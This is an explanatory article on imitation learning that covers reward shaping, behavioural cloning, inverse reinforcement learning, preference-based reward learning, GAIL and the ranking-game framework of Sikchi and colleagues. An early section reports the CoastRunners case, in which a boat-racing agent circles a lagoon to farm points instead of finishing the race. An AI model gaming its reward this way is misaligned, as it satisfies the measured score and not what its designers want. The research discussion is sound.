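# Imitation learning as a ranking game between a policy and a learned reward

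## Policies, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from examples of good behaviour instead of from a hand-written score. It developed alongside reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In reinforcement learning, the function that produces the reward, called the reward function, is given. Much of imitation learning tries to recover a reward function from data, which are either recordings of an expert or judgements that one behaviour is better than another. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) treats this task as a game between a learner that fits the reward function and a learner that maximises the reward.

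### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean. An engineer can write an approximate reward, but the robot will then maximise the approximation.

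OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

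One response is to reward only the final outcome. For a robot that has to open a door, Microsoft Research gives the example of a reward of 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is harder to exploit, but the robot learns nothing until it opens the door by accident. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these make the reward easier to exploit again. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed which behaviour was optimal. Shaping is guaranteed not to do this only if it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every state and the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering, so that driving in circles earns nothing extra.

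The ground-truth reward is the reward that would express what people really want. Experimenters often know it because their benchmark tasks come with a score, and they hide it from the learner to test methods meant for tasks where nobody can write the reward down.

### States, policies and returns

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (for the boat, its position, speed and surroundings), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ.

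A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that followed. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. Both the environment and the policy may involve chance, so the relevant quantity is the expected return, J(R; π), which is the average return over all trajectories the policy might produce.

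The same quantity has a second form, which matters more for what follows. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can ask how often the policy visits each state-action pair, counting later visits for less. This is the visitation distribution:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one, since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ) whenever γ is below one. Now take the expected return and collect its terms by place instead of by time. Each R(s, a) appears once, multiplied by the discounted chance of being there, which is ρ(s, a)/(1 − γ). Summing over all pairs gives

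J(R; π) = E_ρ[R] / (1 − γ)

so the expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on the policy and not on the reward. If γ is 0.9 and an expert spends 70 percent of its discounted time in states worth 1 and the rest in states worth 0, its return is 0.7/0.1 = 7. A learner that spends 40 percent of its time in the good states gets 4. The difference of 3 is the imitation gap: the expert's expected return minus the learner's, under the ground-truth reward. A claim that one behaviour is at least as good as another becomes, in this notation, an inequality between two weighted averages of a single function.

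### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to close the imitation gap, and it does not use rewards. It treats demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert, as labelled examples. Any standard supervised method can then train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state.

Supervised learning normally assumes that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs. That assumption fails here because the policy's own actions determine which states it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyze how errors can compound as a result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts T steps and a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits. An early mistake can carry the agent into states that the expert never entered, where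 the policy has had no training and may keep failing until the end. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and can lead to up to T steps of failure, so the expected number of extra failures can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the guarantee permits failure at every step, whereas one would expect a single mistake if errors did not compound.

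In Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the data with these answers added. The performance lost through the learner's mistakes then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps. DAgger needs the expert to be available throughout training.

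It has become less clear how badly errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that the imitation gap grows only linearly with the length of the task if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learned policy uses one set of parameters at every time step. If the total return also has a fixed ceiling, the gap does not grow with length at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised gap stayed flat or shrank slightly as they lengthened the task. The main results assume that the class of policies contains the expert's policy, and quadratic growth can return for experts who randomise. The old bound is correct when only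 the learner's error rate is known, but it overstates the case against cloning as people now practise it. Foster and colleagues still expect instabilities in practice that current theory is too coarse to explain.

### Inferring what the expert is after

A cloned policy reproduces the expert's actions but does not represent their purpose. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as the difference between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" it acts as it does. If a door handle moves or the robot gets a longer arm, the recorded actions may be useless, even though the goal is still to open the door.

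Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's purpose. It looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises that reward. In practice the two stages usually alternate. The algorithm starts from a guessed reward, trains a policy on it, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the policy, and trains again.

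Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does so trivially, because every policy is then equally good, and doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. These cases are harmless or easy to exclude. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a harder case, in which rewards disagree about states the demonstrations never reach. Racers who never enter the lagoon show only that it was not worth the detour. Its value stays largely open, and a learner that starts inside the lagoon gets no guidance from them. More data of the same kind does not solve this, because the reward stays unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour,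 as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note.

Algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the expert's policy as widely as possible from other policies, and they added a penalty. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, explains that this penalty pushes the reward towards being non-zero in only a few states. Gleave and Toyer's primer covers maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which they consider the most popular version. It models the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus lets the algorithm treat an expert's slips as random errors, whereas without it a single slip could rule out every interesting reward.

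The ambiguity may not matter if the aim is only to perform as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. Suppose the true reward is a weighted combination of a few measurable features, such as progress along the course and number of collisions. Then the return is the same weighted combination of the discounted totals of those features, so a learner that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's return, even if it doesn't know the weights.

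### Demonstrations without actions

So far each demonstration has included the expert's actions. Often they are missing. A video of a person turning a pen between their fingers shows where the pen and the fingers went, but not the forces that moved them, and a robot hand with different joints could not reuse those forces anyway. Learning from observation is the setting in which the learner has only the expert's states. (Some authors, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis among them, keep the word "demonstration" for recordings that include actions.)

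Behavioural cloning cannot be applied directly to demonstrations that record only states, because it has no action labels to predict. Some methods first train a model to predict which action led from one state to the next, then clone the predicted actions. Sikchi and colleagues object that this assumes only one action could have caused each change of state, and that errors still compound when the policy runs. Inverse reinforcement learning adapts more easily. The reward becomes a function of the state alone, the visitation distribution counts states instead of state-action pairs, and the formula for the return keeps the same form. The harder part is learning the policy, which has to find by trial and error which actions lead to the states the expert visited.

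### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot even if they cannot control the robot well enough to perform one. Christiano and colleagues built a system for such tasks. It showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and the person chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The system fitted a neural network reward to these answers while the agent trained on the current version of that reward.

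Fitting a reward to answers of this kind requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace to work by Zermelo on chess in 1928 and to its independent rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor i has a positive strength wᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). For behaviour, the strength of a clip or trajectory is the exponential of its return. Writing R(A) and R(B) for the returns of A and B,

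Pr(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Returns of 3 and 2 give a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Doubling the original returns to 6 and 4 raises the probability to 0.88. In this model, the scale of the reward therefore determines how consistently the judge picks the better option, though it does not affect which policy is optimal.

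Training then penalises the reward network for assigning a low probability to the choice a person made. If the current reward gives A a probability of 0.73 and the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; had the person chosen B, it would be 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all recorded comparisons. Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This changes 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, so that one careless answer about an obvious pair does not distort the fit. The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. Hamilton and colleagues report that the main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, usually gives very similar results, although it replaces the logistic curve with one derived from the normal distribution.

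### What the two kinds of data cost

Christiano and colleagues measured how much human time comparisons take. Their contractors spent three to five seconds on an average query, so the 700 queries for each simulated robotics task took between 35 minutes and an hour. Across all the experiments with human judges, each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The judges were not experts, and they saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. But each answer provides hardly more information than a single yes or no, and Sikchi and colleagues warn that learning a reward over many variables takes many comparisons.

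One demonstration supplies hundreds of states, all from behaviour worth copying. But demonstrations don't rank behaviour that is worse than the expert's. Microsoft Research observes that even an endless supply would not let a robot learn which of two poor attempts is better. The effort needed to collect demonstrations depends heavily on the task. Sikchi and colleagues consider comparisons typically much easier to collect than expert demonstrations, while Gleave and Toyer consider demonstrations easy to provide and comparisons more mentally demanding for the user. They have different situations in mind. A carmaker can record its customers' driving at almost no extra cost. Someone who wants a robot hand to turn a pen must either operate the hand through every movement, which records the actions, or film their own hand, which is far more natural but doesn't record them.

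## The ranking game and the methods it contains

One can write both expert demonstrations and preferences between two clips as inequalities between visitation distributions. A person who prefers clip A to clip B supplies one inequality directly. A demonstration supplies another if one assumes that the expert does at least as well as the learner. The ranking game of Sikchi and colleagues accepts any collection of such inequalities.

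### The two players

The game has two objectives, one for each player:

policy player: choose π to maximise J(R; π)

reward player: choose R to minimise L(D; R)

D is a set of comparisons of the form ρᵢ ⪯ ρⱼ, which means that the behaviour with visitation distribution ρⱼ is at least as good as the behaviour with distribution ρᵢ. A reward satisfies the comparison if its average under ρᵢ is no higher than its average under ρⱼ. The ranking loss L measures how poorly R fits the comparisons. The all-zero reward satisfies every comparison, so a useful loss also has to favour rewards that separate the two behaviours in each comparison.

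Suppose a boat divides its discounted time between a race course, a lagoon and a harbour. The expert spends 70 percent on the course, 10 percent in the lagoon and 20 percent in the harbour, while the current policy spends 40, 40 and 20 percent. A reward of 1 on the course and 0 elsewhere averages 0.7 for the expert and 0.4 for the policy, so it satisfies the comparison by ranking the expert higher. A reward that also gives 0.5 in the lagoon satisfies it too, with averages of 0.75 and 0.6.

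To get a particular method from this outline, one chooses which comparisons go into D, which loss the reward player minimises, and how far each player moves before the other responds. In the basic algorithm, one round goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it visits, along with its actions if the demonstrations include actions.
2. Fill D with the expert-agent comparison, which ranks the expert's visits above the policy's.
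3. Train the reward function to lower the ranking loss on D.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the new reward.

The next round replaces the old comparison with one that involves the updated policy. This new comparison is assumed without anyone judging it, and it becomes false if the policy outperforms the expert.

### Apprenticeship learning as a game

The algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 already had most of this structure. Write w for the vector of feature weights, limited to length 1, and μ for a policy's discounted feature totals. In each iteration the algorithm finds the weights that give the largest margin t for which

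w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ found so far.

It then trains an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until t falls to a chosen tolerance ε. Each line of this constraint compares the expert with an agent, with a margin. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward step as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every strategy so far, and the policy step as searching for a strategy that the classifier labels as the expert.

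Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of iterations grows only slightly faster than the number of features. When the algorithm stops, whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on its list comes within ε of the expert. Which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or let the agent draw one at random at the start of each run. With suitable probabilities, this mixture performs close to the expert under all permitted weights.

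*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the problem as a zero-sum game. One player picks the policy, and the other picks the reward's feature weights to make that policy look worst relative to the expert. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer has to know in advance which features are desirable.

Requiring non-negative weights allows Syed and Schapire's learner to do substantially better than the expert. Abbeel and Ng's weights can have either sign, so any departure from the expert's totals counts against the learner under some weighting, even if it is an improvement. With non-negative weights, a learner that obtains more of every desirable feature than the expert scores higher under every weighting. Syed and Schapire's method can also run without an expert, since the learner can still try to do well under the least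 favourable weights.

### Why the worst-case reward bounds the imitation gap

These methods share one objective. Write f for a candidate reward and F for the class of candidates that the reward player searches. The policy solves

min over π of max over f in F of ( E_ρᴱ[f] − E_ρ^π[f] )

where ρᴱ and ρ^π are the visitation distributions of the expert and the policy. The inner maximum picks the reward under which the policy falls furthest behind the expert, and the outer minimum picks the policy for which this worst case is mildest.

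The learner never sees the ground-truth reward R, but a small worst case is still informative about it. By the formula for the expected return,

J(R; expert) − J(R; π) = ( E_ρᴱ[R] − E_ρ^π[R] ) / (1 − γ)

If the true reward R belongs to F, the inner maximum is at least as large as the value at R, so the imitation gap is at most the inner maximum divided by 1 − γ. A policy that reduces the maximum to zero matches the expert under every reward in F, including R.

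In the boat example, let F contain all rewards between 0 and 1. The worst case for the current policy is a reward of 1 on the course and 0 in the lagoon, which gives a difference of 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the imitation gap is at most 3. If the ground-truth reward is 1 on the course, 0.5 in the lagoon and 0 in the harbour, the actual gap is (0.75 − 0.6)/0.1 = 1.5, which is within the bound. If F instead contains only rewards that depend on time in the harbour, the inner maximum is zero because both boats spend 20 percent of their time there, but the true gap is still 1.5.

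The guarantee therefore requires a large enough class. If the features can only approximate the true reward, the extra loss in Abbeel and Ng's setting is at most proportional to the largest approximation error. The class also needs a limit on the size of its rewards, because doubling f doubles the difference and an unlimited class would have no maximum. But if the true rewards ran from 0 to 10 while F stopped at 1, the bound could fail again.

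*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) generalised this argument. It bounds the imitation gap over T steps when the learner keeps the worst-case difference per step to ε. In the game above, the gap is at most proportional to εT. For methods that train only on the expert's states, such as behavioural cloning, the bound is again quadratic, εT². If an expert corrects the learner during training, as in DAgger, the bound is εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. The three games differ mainly in the state-action distributions they compare (AIhub).

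These bounds hold for any algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain much by changing only its own. Swamy and colleagues assume such an algorithm exists, but alternating updates to two neural networks may fail to find an approximate equilibrium.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Hand-picked features make F small and easy to search, but they rarely capture everything the expert cares about. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked at the opposite extreme, where F contains every function of state and action. The learner can then succeed only by matching the expert's visitation distribution exactly. This is impractical with few recordings of a large environment, because the recordings leave out most of it, and a learner that matched them exactly would never visit the rest.

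Their method, known as GAIL, keeps the large class and adds a penalty. Ho and Ermon work with a cost c, the negative of a reward, and require it to be below zero. The difference between learner and expert is then E_ρ^π[c] − E_ρᴱ[c]. From this they subtract the penalty E_ρᴱ[−c − log(1 − eᶜ)]. The two terms in E_ρᴱ[c] cancel and leave

E_ρ^π[c] + E_ρᴱ[log(1 − eᶜ)]

Now write c as log D, where D is a number between 0 and 1. The reward player's objective becomes

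maximise E_ρ^π[log D(s, a)] + E_ρᴱ[log(1 − D(s, a))]

This is the standard objective for a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The classifier is called the discriminator, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The policy receives a reward of −log D, which is high when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. When the discriminator is optimal, its score on this objective measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two visitation distributions, which is zero only when they are identical.

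GAIL samples trajectories from the current policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, then updates the policy by reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far the policy can move. An optional bonus for unpredictable actions, like the one in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, keeps the policy from converging too early.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts that they had trained on the true costs. On most of the harder tasks, it reached at least 70 percent of expert performance with almost every amount of data. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 percent. The two earlier apprenticeship learning methods, whose rewards were linear in features, did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Cloning needed less data than GAIL only on a simple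 reaching arm. However, it trained on just 70 percent of each dataset and used the rest to decide when to stop, which put it at a disadvantage when data were scarce. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning with the true cost.

GAIL produces a good policy, but its learned reward is not a good description of the task. In the boat example, the best possible discriminator gives D = ρ^π/(ρ^π + ρᴱ), which is 0.36 on the course, 0.8 in the lagoon and 0.5 in the harbour. The corresponding rewards are 1.01, 0.22 and 0.69. The harbour has a higher learned reward than the lagoon because the learner already visits it as often as the expert does, even though the harbour's ground-truth reward is lower. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is the same in every state. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation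 Learning*, a 2018 survey, does not count GAIL as full inverse reinforcement learning.

The method also works without the expert's actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) introduced GAIfO, whose discriminator receives pairs of successive states instead of states and actions.

### How the ranking game reduces to earlier methods

To recover the min-max game, let D contain only the expert-agent comparison and define the loss as

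L(D; R) = E_ρ^π[R] − E_ρᴱ[R]

Minimising this loss, which Sikchi and colleagues call the supremum loss, maximises the gap between expert and policy, so the reward player computes the inner maximum. The policy player maximises J(R; π), which amounts to maximising E_ρ^π[R]. This also minimises the gap, because the expert's average does not depend on π, so the two players together solve the min-max problem. Adding Ho and Ermon's penalty to the reward player's loss gives GAIL. Other penalties give other forms of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a reward to separate the expert from the learner. Sikchi and colleagues group all of these under the supremum loss, but the penalties affect what the reward looks like and how easily a policy can learn from it.

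Reward learning from ranked trajectories comes from a different choice of D. Let D contain only offline comparisons among recorded trajectories. The discounted visits along a trajectory form a visitation distribution, so a ranking of two trajectories is also a ranking of two distributions. For the loss, take the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the recorded preferences:

L(D; R) = sum over comparisons of ln(1 + exp(−(R(better) − R(worse))))

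Here R(better) and R(worse) are the returns of the two trajectories. The policy does not appear in this expression, so the reward player can finish before the policy player starts. Sikchi and colleagues' main example is T-REX, a 2019 method that trains on ranked recordings of imperfect behaviour. T-REX fits the definition of the game only as a limiting case, because its reward does not change with the policy.

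### From a zero-sum to a general-sum game

In the min-max game, the reward player raises the gap between expert and policy and the policy player lowers it, so the game is zero-sum. In the ranking game, the reward player can minimise any loss over the comparisons, and it can succeed without making the policy do worse. With T-REX, for example, the policy's return can rise from 4 to 7 without changing the reward player's loss. The ranking game is therefore general-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs need not cancel, and theorems about zero-sum games no longer apply automatically. One such theorem shows that in Swamy and colleagues' game, the worst-case gap at the solution is zero if the learner can represent the expert's policy. A new ranking loss needs its own proof that its equilibrium lies near the expert.

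Sikchi and colleagues argue that the supremum loss suits comparisons between an expert and a learner but rules out comparisons among poor behaviours. One could still add such comparisons to the loss, but the boat example shows the problem this would cause. Suppose boat A spends 30 percent of its time on the course and 70 percent in the lagoon, while boat B spends 10 percent on the course and 90 percent in the harbour. With the same ground-truth reward as before (1 on the course, 0.5 in the lagoon, 0 in the harbour), A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.1. A judge correctly ranks A above B, and the reward player now chooses rewards between 0 and 1 to maximise the sum of two gaps, expert minus policy and A minus B.

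| Policy's time on course, in lagoon, in harbour | Summed differences in the three places | Largest total gap | Average ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 10%, 20% (same as expert) | 0.2, 0.7, −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 20%, 80%, 0% | 0.7, 0, −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The largest total gap is the sum of the positive differences, since the reward player gives 1 wherever the difference is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The policy player chooses the smaller total, which means spending 80 percent of its time in the lagoon instead of copying the expert, so a correct comparison has made the outcome worse. Given that A is better than B, the supremum loss makes A look as good as possible, although the judge said only that A was the better of two poor attempts. A loss that aims for a limited gap can avoid this extreme, and at least one reward, the ground truth, satisfies both comparisons.

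### Which methods use which data

A few earlier systems combined demonstrations with comparisons. Sikchi and colleagues list two, DemPref and a system for Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), both of which ask a person for new comparisons during training. The table compares them with the methods above and with rank-game, the algorithm Sikchi and colleagues built on their framework. Rank-game's regression ranking loss, L_k, pulls rewards towards a chosen number k on the better behaviour and towards 0 on the worse.

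| Method | Expert data | Comparisons among other behaviours | Loss | Live human queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning (2004) | States | None | Supremum, reward linear in features | No |
| Game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (2007) | Demonstrations, optional | None | Supremum, non-negative weights | No |
| GAIL | States and actions | None | Supremum with a penalty | No |
| GAIfO | States only | None | Supremum with a penalty | No |
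| T-REX | None | Offline | Bradley-Terry | No |
| Christiano and colleagues' system | None | Clips of the learner | Bradley-Terry | Yes |
| DemPref | With or without actions | Yes | Bradley-Terry, reward linear in features | Yes |
| Ibarz and colleagues' system | States and actions | Yes | Bradley-Terry | Yes |
| rank-game | With or without actions | Offline or generated | L_k | No |

### What the 2023 framework adds

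Much of the framework is a new description of existing methods. Calling the expert-agent gap a ranking changes none of GAIL's computations, and Abbeel and Ng had already fitted rewards to pairwise constraints. The description is still useful because it identifies the loss as what kept earlier methods from using both demonstrations and preferences. Adversarial imitation had no good way to learn from a ranking of two failed trajectories, and T-REX had no way to update its reward as the policy changed.

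Rank-game is new in successfully combining two sources of data. It trains a single non-linear reward on an expert's behaviour, with or without recorded actions, and on a fixed set of comparisons among poor behaviours, without anyone having to answer questions during training. This depends on the loss L_k, which can handle both sources, although Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that a similar loss already existed for generating images. They also make the update schedule an explicit design choice by letting either player lead. The framework does not make the comparisons themselves more reliable, and Sikchi and colleagues list its lack of a method for handling noisy preferences as a limitation.

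## What pairwise comparisons settle about a reward and what they leave open

The comparisons in D limit what can be learned about the reward, whatever the loss or training schedule. Each comparison imposes one linear inequality on the reward, so working out how much information they contain is largely a linear algebra problem.

### Comparisons as inequalities

Write the rewards of all the states as a list of numbers R, and a behaviour's visitation distribution as a list ρ of the same length. The behaviour's average reward is then ρ·R, and the ranking game's condition for satisfying a comparison becomes

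(ρ_better − ρ_worse) · R ≥ 0

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. The expert divides its time between them as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the agent as (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The difference is (0.6, 0, −0.6), so the comparison requires 0.6·R_A − 0.6·R_C ≥ 0, or R_A ≥ R_C. It doesn't constrain R_B, because both spend 20 percent of their time in B.

Now suppose a judge ranks a third behaviour, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), below the expert and above the agent. Subtracting it from the expert gives (0.6, −0.6, 0), so R_A ≥ R_B. Subtracting the agent from it gives (0, 0.6, −0.6), so R_B ≥ R_C. Together, these give the order R_A ≥ R_B ≥ R_C, which makes the original comparison of expert and agent redundant.

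The rewards that satisfy a set of comparisons form a cone, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. This cone contains both (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). Splitting time equally between A and C averages 0.5 under either reward, while staying in B averages 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so which option is better depends on the reward.

Further comparisons can narrow down the magnitude. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no ranking, so one can set R_A = 1 and R_C = 0 (assuming that A is strictly better than C). If a judge correctly prefers staying in B to a behaviour that spends a share p of its time in A and the rest in C, then R_B is at least p. By starting at p = 0.5 and halving the interval after each answer, one can locate R_B to within about 0.001 with ten correct answers.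 However, this works only if the environment allows those behaviours and the judge can distinguish between options that are nearly equal.

### The constant reward and the need for a margin

Any reward that is the same in every state, such as the all-zero reward, satisfies every comparison. Each visitation distribution sums to one, so the difference between two of them sums to zero, and a constant reward turns the inequality into 0 ≥ 0. Requiring strict inequalities excludes constant rewards but still allows (0.001, 0.0005, 0), which is almost as uninformative to a learner in practice.

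A margin fixes this. Suppose that rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and that the better behaviour must lead by at least 0.3 in both of the judge's comparisons. Then R_A − R_B and R_B − R_C must each be at least 0.5, so the only reward that fits is (1, 0.5, 0). With a margin of 0.4, no reward fits. But B's value of 0.5 comes from the designer's choice of margin and range, since the judge never said that B lies halfway between A and C.

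A loss function has a similar effect without a hard cut-off. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a constant reward has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on each comparison of equally long trajectories, and the loss falls as the preferred trajectory's return rises further above the other's. Any loss that picks one reward out of the cone therefore adds assumptions about magnitude to the judge's comparisons.

### What an expert's behaviour determines

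Sikchi and colleagues justify the use of preferences partly by claiming that even unlimited expert data cannot imply a total ordering over trajectories, whereas preferences can. For an expert who always acts optimally, the claim holds. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Rename the actions so that the expert always takes action 1, and let P₁ and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and for another action a. As lecture slides from Brown University (2024) set it out, the condition is

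(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the return that the expert can expect from each state. The condition therefore says that taking another action for one step, then going back to the expert's policy, does not lead to better states on average. This is a large set of comparisons, but the expert is on the better side of every one.

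If the expert's behaviour is the best available in the three-state example, then R_A ≥ R_B and R_A ≥ R_C, but the order of B and C is left open. The rewards (1, 0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.2, 0.8) both rank the expert first. The behaviour that stays mostly in B scores 0.76 to the agent's 0.40 under the first reward, and 0.34 to 0.70 under the second. One comparison of these two inferior behaviours would decide between the rewards, but more recordings of the expert would not.

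The claim is less accurate for experts who make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. One case is data from a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose chance of taking an action falls exponentially with the return it gives up. If such an expert chooses between two actions 73 percent to 27, the better one is worth about 1 more, in units set by how noisy the expert is. An optimal expert would take the better action every time, whether the difference was 1 or 100.

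With unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational expert, only two kinds of change to the reward remain undetectable. One is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ assigns a value to each state. The other redistributes reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and redistribution leaves it unchanged, so the data do determine the order of all policies. (Redistribution can still reorder individual trajectories if the environment involves chance, so Sikchi and colleagues' claim survives in that narrower sense.)

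This result is hard to use in practice. If an action lowers the return by 20 in those same units, the expert takes it about twice in a billion visits to the state, so the data would rarely show how bad it is. Skalse and colleagues also note that human demonstrators are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. In a comparison, a judge can evaluate a serious mistake even if no expert has made it.

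Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the only goal is an optimal policy in the same environment. But reinforcement learning may not find the optimum, so the order of suboptimal behaviours still matters. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies.

### Several environments

Observing the expert in more than one environment also narrows the set of possible rewards. A shaping term contains the discount factor, so a term that doesn't affect behaviour at one discount rate generally will at another. For experts with this kind of noise, the policies under two discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant.

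Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources with different ambiguities narrow down the reward more together than either does alone. But they find that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and they suggest using several environments to reduce them. Combining demonstrations with preferences may therefore add little when data is unlimited, so its main benefit has to come from needing less data or making the policy easier to train. The theorems do not cover finite datasets.

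The same ambiguity becomes a problem when a designer reuses a reward in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching X and 0 for Y has the same average as the reverse, so the expert's behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the action always leads to X in the new environment, the first reward averages 1 and the second 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward learned from such data could have any average value. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. Comparing a clip that reaches X with one that reaches Y would remove the ambiguity in the example above.

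### Noiseless comparisons, noisy comparisons and lotteries

A noiseless judge always picks the option with the higher return, so its answers show how the options rank but not how far apart their returns are. For example, the judge ranks three outcomes the same way whether they are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 or 1, 0.4 and 0. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or worst should take the middle outcome in the first case and gamble in the second. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as insufficient for finding an optimal policy in some environments. Longer clips help when they combine several states, because the judge must then weigh one state's reward against another's.

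A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does, because under the Bradley-Terry model the frequency of each answer gives the difference between the two clips' returns. Skalse and colleagues show that if the judge compares clips of every length, including empty ones, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. For example, comparing a single step with an empty clip gives that step's reward. If all clips have the same number of steps, the answers can't determine a constant added to every reward, because adding it doesn't change how often the judge gives each answer.

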